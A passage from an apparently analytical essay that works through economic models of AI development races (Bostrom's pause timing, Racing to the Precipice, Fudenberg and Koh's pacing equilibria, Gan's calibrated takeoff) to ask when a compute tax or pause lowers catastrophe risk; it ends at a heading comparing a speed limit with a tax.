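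A commenter objected that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely anti-ageing medicine is. The main tables in effect assume that it will not arrive. Others raised cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, which would also make an early death less final. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would lengthen the best delay for people now alive. But almost nobody signs up for cryonics, and research on ageing has been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research, which Bostrom counts as another reason to start any pause as late as possible. Bostrom gave no probability, so the objection stands. For someone who expects large gains from medicine in the next few decades, the delays in the tables are too short.

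The background danger could also rise, which would shorten the best pause. AI that is almost superintelligent might make biological weapons easier to build or help start a war. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in death rates around that time would more likely be an increase, since new treatments need years of trials before they reach most people.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The model so far assumes that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom's more elaborate model lets the rate change once artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes possible. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems and do not know how the dangerous one will work. Afterwards, they can examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in safety research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier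 problems.

In one of the eight scenarios, AGI is five years away and launch risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI arrives, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about three and a half months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the following five years and 2 percent after that. The risk therefore falls by 48 percent in the first 16 months after AGI arrives, a drop that would take almost 13 years at 5 percent a year.

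With such a burst ahead, the best plan usually includes a pause once AGI exists. In this scenario the pause lasts about 9 months if the risk starts at 20 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 50 percent and 5 years if it starts at 95 percent. Bostrom also lets the decision-maker hurry through the years before AGI. At a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best plan is then to build AGI immediately and hold it back for 1.3 years, which brings the launch 3.7 years earlier than with no hurry and no pause. At 80 percent there is no reason to hurry, and the best total wait is 7.2 years. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down before deploying it widely.

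Bostrom chose the rates of progress to illustrate the idea and advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. If most safety knowledge came from slow work on theory or institutions, the burst would be smaller and the years before AGI would matter more.

### A tax that bites early

Bostrom lists taxes on data centres among the policies that would slow AI whatever their purpose, but does not work out their effect. The scenario above allows a rough calculation. Suppose a company would launch AGI as soon as it could, and a tax delays the launch by 4.1 months while launch risk is falling by only 5 percent a year. For comparison, a pause of the same length could begin once the system exists. About 0.9 percent of people would die of ordinary causes during either delay.

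| | Risk at launch | Chance that a person now alive survives the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 50% | 50% |
| 4.1 months earlier in development | 49% | 50.4% |
| 4.1 months with the finished system | 34% | 65% |
| Launch at once | 20% | 80% |
| 4.1 months earlier in development | 19.7% | 79.7% |
| 4.1 months with the finished system | 14% | 85.5% |

An early delay is nearly worthless to people now alive if the risk is 50 percent, and does them slight harm if it is 20 percent. Someone who counts only extinction would still welcome it in both cases, but would get far more from the later pause. This is bad news for a tax at a constant rate, which causes most of its delay early in the takeoff period. A rising rate would help, but even a very high tax on research compute does not stop a company from deploying a system that it has already built. (Gan compares early and late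 pauses too, in the calibrated model taken up below.)

An early tax could still help by giving the leading developer more time to pause later. In the example of developers A and B, the tax stretches A's lead from 3 months to 4.5. In Bostrom's scenario, the fastest safety progress lasts about 3.5 months after AGI arrives. With the longer lead, A could spend that whole period studying its system and still launch first, which a 3-month lead would not allow. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up.

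Politics may work in the other direction. One of the many dangers Bostrom lists is that a pause comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they become less willing to pause when it would do more good. Voters might react the same way after years of AI slowed by a tax. Bostrom stresses that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, since the real choice is among imperfect measures with many side effects.

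### Waiting for test results

A decision-maker who does not know how dangerous a system is can test it while waiting. In Bostrom's last model, the risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. One test can expose a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk.

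Even these crude tests improve the outcome in all eight scenarios, though not always by lengthening the wait. When AGI is five years away, as in the scenario above, they lengthen the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the average risk at launch from 20 percent to 17. In another scenario they shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the average risk rises from 15 percent to 17, because systems that keep passing can launch sooner than the rest. The benefit comes from launching safe systems early and holding dangerous ones back. A tax delays both by the same amount unless the government ties the rate to the test results.

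## Models in which delay buys no safety

In the previous section, the launch became safer as the years passed. In many other models of AI competition, time alone adds no safety knowledge. In these models, safety depends on what developers spend on it, or danger depends only on how advanced the technology is. A uniform slowdown can still change the risk, sometimes for the worse.

### Races without a calendar

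*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), the best-known model of an AI race, does not include dates. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike each other's victory. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

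Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of collecting the prize. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. Cutting safety gives it a higher payoff when es is greater than Δ, so the leader can choose safety of at most Δ/e without giving the other team a reason to do so. With a lead of 0.3, the AI is safe with probability 30 percent if enmity is complete (e = 1) and 60 percent if e is 0.5.

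A tax that changes neither Δ nor e does not change the danger, no matter when the race ends. But a tax could change Δ. Suppose that complete precautions would take developer A ten months, and that A's lead over B is three months, which corresponds to the 0.3 in the example. The tax on A and B stretched that lead to 4.5 months. If precautions still take ten months, A can now reach a safety level of 0.45 without falling behind B. If the precautions depend on the taxed compute and slow down as much as everything else, the level stays at 0.3.

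*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. Giving each firm fewer resources always delays AGI, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom given that AGI arrives, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. Below that value, firms expect to gain from AGI, while above it they expect to lose but race anyway, because doom would hit them even if they stayed out.

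Extra resources can make AGI safer when few firms are developing it, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work. A tax that takes resources away would then make AGI more dangerous, but with many firms the tax would make it safer.

A small race with the same ingredients shows why. Let the risk of doom equal the share of resources that the winning firm spent on speed, and let doom cost every firm as much as the prize is worth. Call the speed share y and the number of firms n, and let k be the rate at which a firm devoted entirely to speed would reach AGI, divided by the rate at which firms discount the future. In equilibrium, where no firm gains by changing its split,

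k(3n − 1)y² + [4 − k(n − 1)]y = 1

The table sets the discount rate at 10 percent a year and k at 2, and then halves every firm's resources. These values are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| Firms | Risk of doom, full resources | Risk of doom, half resources | Average wait for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.2% | 23.9% | 10.8 years, rising to 21.0 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.7 years, rising to 13.3 |
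| 5 | 27.3% | 26.7% | 3.7 years, rising to 7.5 |

A firm that moves resources from speed to safety delays AGI, and the delay is longer when everyone's resources are scarce. Scarcity therefore makes two firms that look forward to AGI hurry, because they dislike the longer delay, but it makes five firms that dread AGI more careful, because they welcome the delay. With three firms, the two effects cancel exactly.

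The critical number of firms in this example is 2 + 1/d, where d is a firm's loss from doom as a multiple of the prize. If firms think they would lose only a tenth of what they hope to win, the critical number is 12, and a tax on any smaller industry raises the risk. If they think they would lose ten times the prize, it is 2.1. So the effect of the tax depends on how much the people running AI companies fear a catastrophe, which is hard to observe. In the table, doubling the wait also changes the risk by less than one percentage point.

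The number of firms has a larger effect than their resources, both in the table and in the paper's argument. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that taxing or restricting resources is not always the answer, and that a government could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A uniform tax doesn't support the remaining firms, and it reduces their number only if it drives weaker ones out.

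### Dearer compute and a less capable winner

Among static models, the one in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closest to representing a tax on compute. Firms buy compute at a common price and divide it between performance and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so if every firm's performance falls by the same proportion, no firm's chance changes. The payoffs don't depend on when advanced AI arrives, so the price affects the risk only through how much compute firms put into each use.

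Performance is p = BX_p^β and safety is s = AX_s^α p^(−θ), where X_p and X_s are the compute used for each, and A and B are constants. The variable s is the odds that the firm does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80 percent chance of no disaster. The exponents α and β are the returns to compute in safety and performance, and θ describes how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Where customers refuse to buy unsafe products, as they might with self-driving cars, θ could be low or even negative.

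Substituting the first equation into the second shows that safety, s, is proportional to X_s^α X_p^(−θβ). If a firm multiplies both kinds of compute by c, safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). Jensen and colleagues find that among identical firms, a higher price makes disaster less likely exactly when θ is greater than α/β, which is when safety falls as firms increase both kinds of compute in proportion.

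If α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. Suppose two firms each have an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster, so the chance that both avoid it is 64 percent. A tax then halves their compute for both purposes. If θ is 2, each firm's odds of avoiding disaster rise from 4 to about 5.7, and the joint probability rises to 72 percent. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall to about 3.4, and the joint probability falls to 59 percent. Firms would also adjust how they split their compute, which makes both changes smaller but does not reverse them.

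However, the improvement when θ is 2 comes from a less capable winner. Half the compute produces only 71 percent of the performance, and the race in this model ends there. A real tax that delays development does not stop it at that level. If the firms continue to their old performance, p returns to its old value and safety depends only on X_s. They would then be as safe as before if they used the same amount of compute on safety, and more dangerous if the tax had led them to use less. So the result supports taxing an industry that would stop at a lower level of capability, but gives little support to taxing one that would reach its old level later.

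The condition is also hard to check. Researchers have measured how performance grows with compute across many tasks, but the paper cites a much smaller literature for safety and does not estimate θ.

Unequal prices can work better in this model. A large enough subsidy to one firm brings the chance of disaster as close to zero as the government likes, because that firm no longer has to worry about competitors and can spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can increase the danger by making a close race more intense. A uniform tax sets the same price for every firm, so it can produce neither effect.

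### Danger that depends on the technology reached

A model of a race that unfolds over time does not necessarily make delay useful. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance at a fixed speed until they decide to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Disaster strikes as if the more advanced technology had crossed an unknown threshold, so the danger ends when both firms stop, even though they keep earning from what they have built. In their September model, by contrast, a dangerous system stays dangerous during a pause.

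Each firm wants to continue as long as the proportional gain in its future profits from going a little further exceeds the added risk of losing them all. Fudenberg and Koh show that the industry stops at a level of technology between two limits. The lower limit is where a monopolist would stop. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and kept believing, wrongly, that the rival was about to quit.

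If both firms slow to two thirds of their speed, monthly profit growth and monthly risk both fall by a third. The comparison between them is the same at every level of technology, so neither limit moves. If the firms still go as far as they would have gone, the probability of disaster is also the same, but any disaster would happen later.

In one of the paper's examples, two firms share a prize that grows with technology, and each firm's share depends on who is ahead. With the settings used for the paper's graphs, the upper limit is 3.5 units of technology, which a firm advancing one unit a year reaches in 3.5 years. The cumulative hazard by then is 1.5, so the probability of disaster is 78 percent. At two thirds of the speed, the firms stop after 5.2 years, and the probability is still 78 percent. If the firms split the prize evenly whatever they did, they would stop at 1.0 units, with a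 22 percent chance of disaster. Most of the danger in this example therefore comes from rivalry, which a uniform slowdown does not remove.

A tax could still lower the risk by making firms stop sooner. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* pay nothing to advance. If they paid a tax for each month of development, the last steps before the stopping point would no longer be worth their cost, and the industry would stop at a lower level. A speed limit that cost the firms nothing would not have this effect. A tax that took a fixed share of profits would not have it either, because it would reduce the gain from advancing and the loss from disaster by the same proportion.

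The firms in these calculations see immediately when a rival stops. If the news arrives after a long enough lag, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Slower development might help here, because a rival would make less progress before the news reached it. Better monitoring is the more direct remedy, since with fast enough news every equilibrium ends in a stop. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's static race, by contrast, teams that knew more about each other's capabilities took more risks. The results differ because in a race that unfolds over time, a firm can respond to a rival's restraint with restraint of its own.

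### Adding up danger by capability level

Whether slower technological growth is more dangerous depends on how risk builds up as technology advances. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. They start by adding up risk over levels of technology instead of over months.

Gan applies the same accounting to AI. Let h(F) be the state hazard per month at capability F, and k(F) the step hazard per unit of capability gained. If t′(F) is the number of months a developer spends per unit of capability, the cumulative hazard on the way from F = 0 to F = 1 is

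H = ∫h(F)·t′(F)dF + ∫k(F)dF

The speed of development appears only in the first term, so if safety knowledge stays fixed, slowing down raises the risk, or leaves it unchanged if there is no state hazard. *Racing to Ruin* models only step hazard.

Speeding up can raise the risk next year, because the world reaches more dangerous technology sooner, and still lower the total risk, because the world also moves past that technology sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the short term can then be a reason to slow down, but concern for humanity's long-term survival is not.

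The argument for speeding through a dangerous period works only if the period after it is safer. If the hazard never falls far enough as technology advances, the cumulative hazard over all time is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and speeding through a few levels of technology only changes when it happens. Gan assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. People who expect AI to be most dangerous after that point have no reason to hurry towards it.

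The finding that delay buys no safety also depends on safety policy responding to technology rather than to the passage of time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample that changes only this assumption. Policy improves with time t regardless of technology, so the hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². Slower growth is then safer. The cumulative hazard is infinite if technology grows faster than 1 + t, 10 if it grows as (1 + t)^0.9, and 2 if it grows as (1 + t)^0.5.

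Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that good policy usually strengthens the case for growth. Richer societies can give up more consumption for safety, and people who expect a prosperous future have more reason to protect it. A tax that delayed prosperity would delay both effects. But they assume a planner who chooses the best policy at every date, and governments facing a takeoff of a year or two might not manage to do that.

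Their main exception concerns step risk. If the step hazard per month is proportional to speed raised to a power ζ, the step term in the formula becomes ∫k(F)·t′(F)^(1−ζ)dF. When ζ is 1, speed cancels out, as before. When ζ is greater than 1, moving faster raises the total step risk, because experiments are more dangerous side by side than one after another. This might apply to a laboratory that starts training its next model before it has understood the last one.

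In the first section's example, where ζ = 1, a tax with no gain in knowledge raised developer A's cumulative hazard from 0.42 to 0.48. If ζ is 2, the step hazard falls from 0.30 to 0.20 and the cumulative hazard falls to 0.38, so the tax helps even though nobody has learned anything. The break-even value is about 1.55, but nobody has measured ζ. Hammond's argument for gaps between models can be read as a claim that ζ is well above 1, although part of that argument is that researchers learn something during the gaps.

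### A year's delay when research teaches nothing

Gan calculates the harm from a slowdown that produces no knowledge, using the calibrated takeoff period of 18 months, a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, and equal amounts of state and step hazard. A rule that fixes capability research at 7.7 percent of compute instead of 50 percent lengthens the takeoff period to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, to about 80 percent.

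A year of extra exposure to dangerous AI does no more harm than that because most of the delay, as with any constant tax, comes early, when the state hazard is small. The rule makes each unit of capability take about 2.5 times as long at the start of the takeoff period, but growing compute reduces this to about 1.3 times by the end. The early delay also does little to help alignment.

A tax of about 550 percent would cut research compute by the same amount if demand is unit-elastic, as the second section assumes. Under Gan's equations, a 100 percent tax raises the probability of catastrophe by about 2.3 percentage points if there is no learning. Gan proves that any constant cut in the research share raises the risk when research produces no knowledge and operating AI carries some danger. This also holds when research produces very little knowledge.

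A rule that delays the later stages does more harm. Gan considers a lag that makes developers do their research with AI models from 21 months earlier. The lag also adds a year, but most of that time falls when capability would otherwise have advanced fastest and the systems are most dangerous. When developers learn nothing from research, the lag raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 points. The advice to save delay for late in the takeoff period therefore makes sense only if developers use the time to learn.

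A pause at the beginning instead lowers the probability of catastrophe, even if the developer learns nothing from it. If a developer stops all capability research for the first 12 months and then resumes with its usual share of compute, the probability falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70 percent. The first, weak system adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard during that year. Compute quadruples in the same period, so the developer resumes at twice the speed it would have had at that capability level without the pause. It finishes in month 23 and spends less time at every dangerous level, which removes 0.201 of state hazard.

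The pause lowers the risk by making the dangerous part of development faster, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's accounting would suggest. But a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because by then the system the developer keeps running is too dangerous.

This result carries over in weaker form to a temporary tax, but not to a permanent one, which slows the crossing of every level. On Gan's equations, a 100 percent tax repealed after the first year of the takeoff period would lower the probability of catastrophe by about 1.4 percentage points without any learning. The developer would finish less than two months late, because its compute would have kept growing and it would move through the later levels faster. A government that repealed the tax for this reason would be relying on that faster progress to reduce the risk.

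### The compute overhang

Many people who worry about pauses would consider that sprint, which is the overhang problem from the second section, the most dangerous part of the plan. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's warning that compute left idle under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended. Bostrom also lists the overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

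The early pause looks safe in Gan's scenario because step hazard is proportional to speed. After the pause, the developer crosses each level between 1.35 and 2 times as fast as it would have without the pause, but Gan assumes that each step is no more dangerous. If ζ is greater than 1, the faster steps are more dangerous, and the added danger can outweigh the time saved. The table compares Gan's assumption with ζ = 2, with the same hazards at full speed. Gan's paper gives the 5.4 and 4.7 points, and the other figures follow from its equations.

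| Restriction, with no gain in safety knowledge | Change in probability of catastrophe, ζ = 1 | Change, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% tax throughout | +2.3 points | +0.3 points |
| 550% tax throughout, or research fixed at 7.7% of compute | +5.4 points | +1.6 points |
| 100% tax for the first year only | −1.4 points | +0.3 points |
| 12-month pause at the start | −4.7 points | +2.7 points |

The pause stops helping when ζ exceeds about 1.6. A permanent tax becomes less harmful as ζ rises, since it slows the steps instead of speeding them up, but the 550 percent tax would need a ζ of about 2.5 to break even. This break-even value is higher than for developer A because state hazard makes up half of the danger in Gan's scenario and less than a third in the example.

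The benefit of the early pause comes from the same burst of speed as the overhang, so someone who fears the overhang can't consistently claim that benefit. Both the overhang and the benefit would shrink if the pause slowed the growth of compute. If compute did not grow at all during the year, the developer would resume where it had stopped, and with nothing learned, the pause would raise the probability of catastrophe by about 0.7 points.

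## Two firms racing against a steadily rising safety threshold

In the models of the previous section, time alone added nothing to safety knowledge. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, whatever the firms do. They ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. They do not study a tax, but we can add one to their model by lowering the firms' top speed. The tax can reduce the danger of a race, and can even lead the firms to stop racing. How much it helps depends on whether the danger ends when the firms reach their goal.

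### The race and the threshold

Two firms choose how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). They can change speed at any time, whereas stopping was final in *Racing to Ruin* by Fudenberg and Koh. The safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, so a racing firm always advances faster than the threshold. Pacing means advancing at exactly speed g.

The hazard is zero while the more capable firm is at or below the safety threshold. Above it, the hazard may jump immediately, rise gradually with distance from the threshold, or both. If the threshold rises at a rate of g = 0.3, a firm that races from the threshold for one unit of time ends up 0.7 above it. If the firm then pauses, the threshold takes about another 2.3 units of time to catch up, and the system remains dangerous until it does.

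A firm's profit at any moment is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. (In the earlier example, A and B were the developers themselves.) Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. With α = 2 and β = 1, an advance of 0.1 raises a firm's profit by 22 percent if its rival doesn't advance and by 11 percent if its rival advances by the same amount. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

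In the model, development costs nothing, and the firms care about a disaster only because they would lose their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to pace themselves if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### When restraint pays

As a race goes on, the firms get further above the threshold and the hazard usually rises. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable to a firm as it is under the actual, changing hazard. It depends most on the hazard early in the race, because firms discount later profits and may not survive to earn them. In one example, g is 0.5, the discount rate is 3, and the hazard is 6.4 times the distance above the threshold. The effective hazard is then 0.9, which is the actual hazard at a distance of only 0.14.

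Let λ be the effective hazard and r the discount rate, and suppose the firms are level with each other and on the threshold. If both race, profits grow at the rate α − β, and each firm is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) for each unit of current profit. If both pace, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no danger, and each firm is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Pacing is worth more when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

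The right side is the profit growth both firms give up by pacing. If the effective hazard is below this cutoff, they cannot keep pacing forever, because a firm that breaks away and races does better than under the agreement. It faces the same danger as if both were racing, and it earns at least as much.

A firm gives up more profit by slowing down if its rival will race regardless. If a leader on the threshold slows to speed g, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, because its own capability grows more slowly while its rival's grows as fast as before. Slowing down is worthwhile for that leader only if λ is above (1 − g)α. A firm that is level or behind cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because its rival's system will still be the most capable one.

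These two cutoffs give the three regimes of the paper's main theorem:

| Effective hazard | Strategies that are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. Suppose the leader is on the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it races at once, it is worth 0.345 per unit of current profit. If it paces until the rival catches up and both then race, it is worth 0.340. If the rival instead paces after catching up, the leader is worth 0.370 by the paper's formula. The leader will therefore slow down only if it expects the rival to stop racing after catching up.

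Firms do not always pace under "pacing only". In the pacing strategy, firms slightly above the threshold wait for safety to catch up. Firms far above it prefer to race forever, because waiting would mean a long period of danger with no growth in capability. A leader somewhat above the threshold may race a little further before pausing, to earn more during the wait.

### When safety almost keeps up

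Faster safety progress makes a race less dangerous, which encourages racing, but it also reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing, which discourages it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as large as the first whenever each further unit of distance adds no more hazard than the one before. Faster safety progress therefore makes pacing an equilibrium in more cases and racing in fewer. A higher hazard has the same effect, and so does greater patience, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race.

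If the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold, racing disappears once safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. As g approaches 1, the gain from racing shrinks to zero while the hazard stays the same, so both cutoffs fall to zero.

If the hazard is proportional to distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even as g approaches 1. A racing firm then pulls away from the threshold very slowly, so the danger shrinks along with the gain. With α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3, racing is an equilibrium at g = 0.5 as long as the hazard is no more than about 7.5 times the distance. As g approaches 1, this limit falls only to 4 times the distance. Better safety research alone may therefore fail to end a race, although it would make the race much less dangerous.

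### Threats, turns and hidden models

Firms that remember past actions can threaten each other. The simplest threat is to pace as long as the other firm does and race forever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing. This is the same condition as for the lower cutoff, so even severe threats cannot make pacing last when the hazard is too low.

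Cooperation between the firms can endanger everyone else. For some values between the cutoffs, both firms can earn more than they would by pacing if they take turns, one racing above the threshold while the other waits. Each accepts the danger from its rival's turn because its own turn will come. So even when companies say they are coordinating, the arrangement that suits them best may carry a risk of disaster.

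Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. In an extension of the model, each firm keeps a new system internal for a fixed lag L before releasing it. Until its release, the system is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor danger. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. Even if the rival then races too, the cheater keeps that lead and the extra profit from it until a disaster occurs.

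If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag. If the effective hazard is above that cutoff but the hazard always stays below (1 − g)α, pacing works only up to some maximum lag. Once the effective hazard reaches (1 − g)α, firms can sustain pacing at any lag, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm that nobody catches. But racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, because if two level firms expect each other to race, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

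A firm would gain less by breaking an agreement if its rivals learned of the breach sooner. This is an argument for the evaluators that Amodei wants AI companies to admit. They would work inside the companies, much as some banking supervisors work inside banks, and would examine training processes as well as finished models. Fudenberg and Koh give the evaluation organisation METR as an example of an outside group that could reveal a company's progress before release.

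### A tax that slows the race

Suppose a uniform tax lowers both firms' top speed from 1 to m but does not slow safety progress. Both firms start at the safety threshold and race to a final capability level A. The hazard is κ times their distance above the threshold. These assumptions and the numbers below are not from Fudenberg and Koh, whose model has no final capability level.

After t units of time, the firms are (m − g)t above the threshold. They reach the final level at time A/m. If all danger ends at that moment, the cumulative hazard is

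κA²(m − g)/(2m²)

A tax keeps the firms closer to the threshold at every date, but it also makes the race last longer. If m is above 2g, the extra time outweighs the smaller gap, so a small further slowdown raises the cumulative hazard. If m is below 2g, further slowing lowers it. When g is 0.5 or more, any slowdown lowers the cumulative hazard.

Now suppose the danger does not end on arrival. The firms stop at level A, but their systems remain dangerous until the safety threshold reaches that level too, at time A/g. The cumulative hazard is then

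(κA²/2)(1/g − 1/m)

and every slowdown lowers it. The table shows both results for g = 0.3 and κA² = 1.

| Top speed m | Time to reach the final level, relative to full speed | Probability of disaster if danger ends on arrival | Probability if danger lasts until safety catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 34% | 57% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 27% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0% | 0% |

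The last column is easier to understand from a graph of capability and safety over time, where both lines start at the same point. The capability line rises with slope m until it reaches A and then stays flat, while the safety line rises with slope g until it meets the capability line at time A/g. The cumulative hazard is κ times the area between the lines. A tax makes the capability line less steep but does not move the safety line or the point where the two lines meet, so the area can only shrink.

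If danger ends on arrival, only the hazard accumulated before arrival counts. A tax lowers the hazard rate but lengthens the period before arrival. Slowing development from full speed to m = 0.6 reduces the total cumulative hazard from 1.17 to 0.83, but raises the portion before arrival from 0.35 to 0.42, or from 30 percent of the total to half.

A moderate tax could easily do harm. With g = 0.3, the probability of disaster before arrival is lower than at full speed only if m is below 0.43. In Gan's calibration, with the unit-elastic demand assumed earlier, a 550 percent tax stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 30, an average speed of 0.6. An average speed of 0.43 would require a tax of about 3,100 percent. A 100 percent tax gives an average speed of 0.81, at which the two probabilities would be 32 and 65 percent. This conversion is rough because capability accelerates in Gan's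 model but rises steadily here.

### Does the danger end on arrival?

Gan suggests one possible reason to assume that danger ends on arrival, which is that an AI that surpasses top experts and is still under control could help align its successors. Gan also notes that any danger after arrival would change the comparison between fast and slow development. If danger does end on arrival, delay may not be useful even with steady safety progress. In a special case of Gan's model, danger comes only from operating AI and is the same at every capability level, apart from the protection that safety knowledge gives. Slower development then adds to the cumulative hazard because it prolongs exposure and the firms gain nothing by reaching dangerous levels later.

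In the threshold example, if the firms go at full speed, safety knowledge when they arrive is enough for a system only 30 percent as advanced as theirs. The danger would end at that moment only if safety knowledge jumped the remaining 70 percent at once. A well-aligned superhuman researcher might eventually produce such a jump, but probably not on its first day, and people would first have to establish that it was well aligned. If it was not, its help could make things worse.

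A tax can help even if the hazard falls when the final system arrives. Suppose the hazard drops at that point to a fraction f of its previous level and then fades as safety catches up. With g = 0.3, every slowdown lowers total risk as long as f is above 0.29. Slowing down therefore still lowers the risk if the final system removes two thirds of the hazard at once, but a moderate tax could raise it if the system removes nine tenths.

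The tax's effect also depends on where the firms start. If they start above the threshold by a tenth of their remaining distance, and danger ends on arrival, the probability of disaster is 36 percent at full speed, 44 percent at m = 0.6 and 43 percent at m = 0.4. Only a very heavy tax would help in that case. If the danger lasts until safety catches up, the starting gap adds the same amount of hazard at every speed, so the tax removes as much hazard as it would without the gap.

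### A tax that stops the race

If there is no final level and both firms race forever, they move ever further above the threshold, and disaster is certain. A tax that leaves m above g only postpones it. For example, with κ = 1 and g = 0.3, lowering m from 1 to 0.6 raises the median time before disaster from 1.4 units to 2.1. Without a final level, the tax makes a lasting difference only if it slows the firms to the speed of safety progress or leads them to pace.

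As long as m stays above g, a tax slows a racing firm but not a pacing one. Pacing then gives up less growth, so the tax can make it more attractive. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the cutoffs become (m − g)(α − β) and (m − g)α. Both fall as the tax rises, while the hazard does not change.

The table shows this for g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and a hazard of 0.3. The last column gives the longest lag at which the firms can sustain pacing, using the paper's result on hidden models and a discount rate of 3.

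| Top speed m | Cutoffs | Equilibria when progress is visible | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 1 | Racing only | None |
| 0.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | Racing and pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 and 0.4 | Racing and pacing | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 and 0.2 | Pacing only | Any |

In this example, slowing the firms by a fifth makes pacing possible, and slowing them by a little more than a third rules out racing as an equilibrium when progress is visible. The tax also makes secrecy less of a problem, since a firm that cheats gains less ground before its rival notices. These large benefits require only a moderate slowdown, and they do not depend on whether danger would end on arrival, because firms that start on the threshold and pace are never in danger.

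The effect is weaker if the hazard is proportional to distance from the threshold. With the same α, β, g and discount rate, and with firms at full speed, racing and pacing are both equilibria when κ is between about 2.9 and 7.5. As m falls towards g, this range moves down to between 2.5 and 5. If κ is 2, racing is therefore the only equilibrium under any tax that leaves m above g. The tax reduces the gain from racing, but it also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, where the hazard is lower. Firms also discount the dangerous later stages more heavily because the tax makes those stages take longer to reach.

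A tax can also come too late. With the constant hazard of 0.3 and m = 0.6, two firms that are level with each other will wait for safety only if they are less than 0.055 above the threshold. That is about as much progress as would raise one firm's profits by 12 percent if its rival stood still. At m = 0.75, the limit is 0.013. If the firms are further above the threshold than this when the tax begins, they will prefer to keep racing. The government could then reduce the danger by taxing them more heavily, but it could not rely on them to wait.

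When racing and pacing are both equilibria, the model does not determine which one the firms choose. If a tax moves them into this range, an agreement to pace could last, but someone still has to negotiate it. Evaluators and public commitments would help by giving each firm a reason to believe that the other will pace.

### A speed limit or a tax

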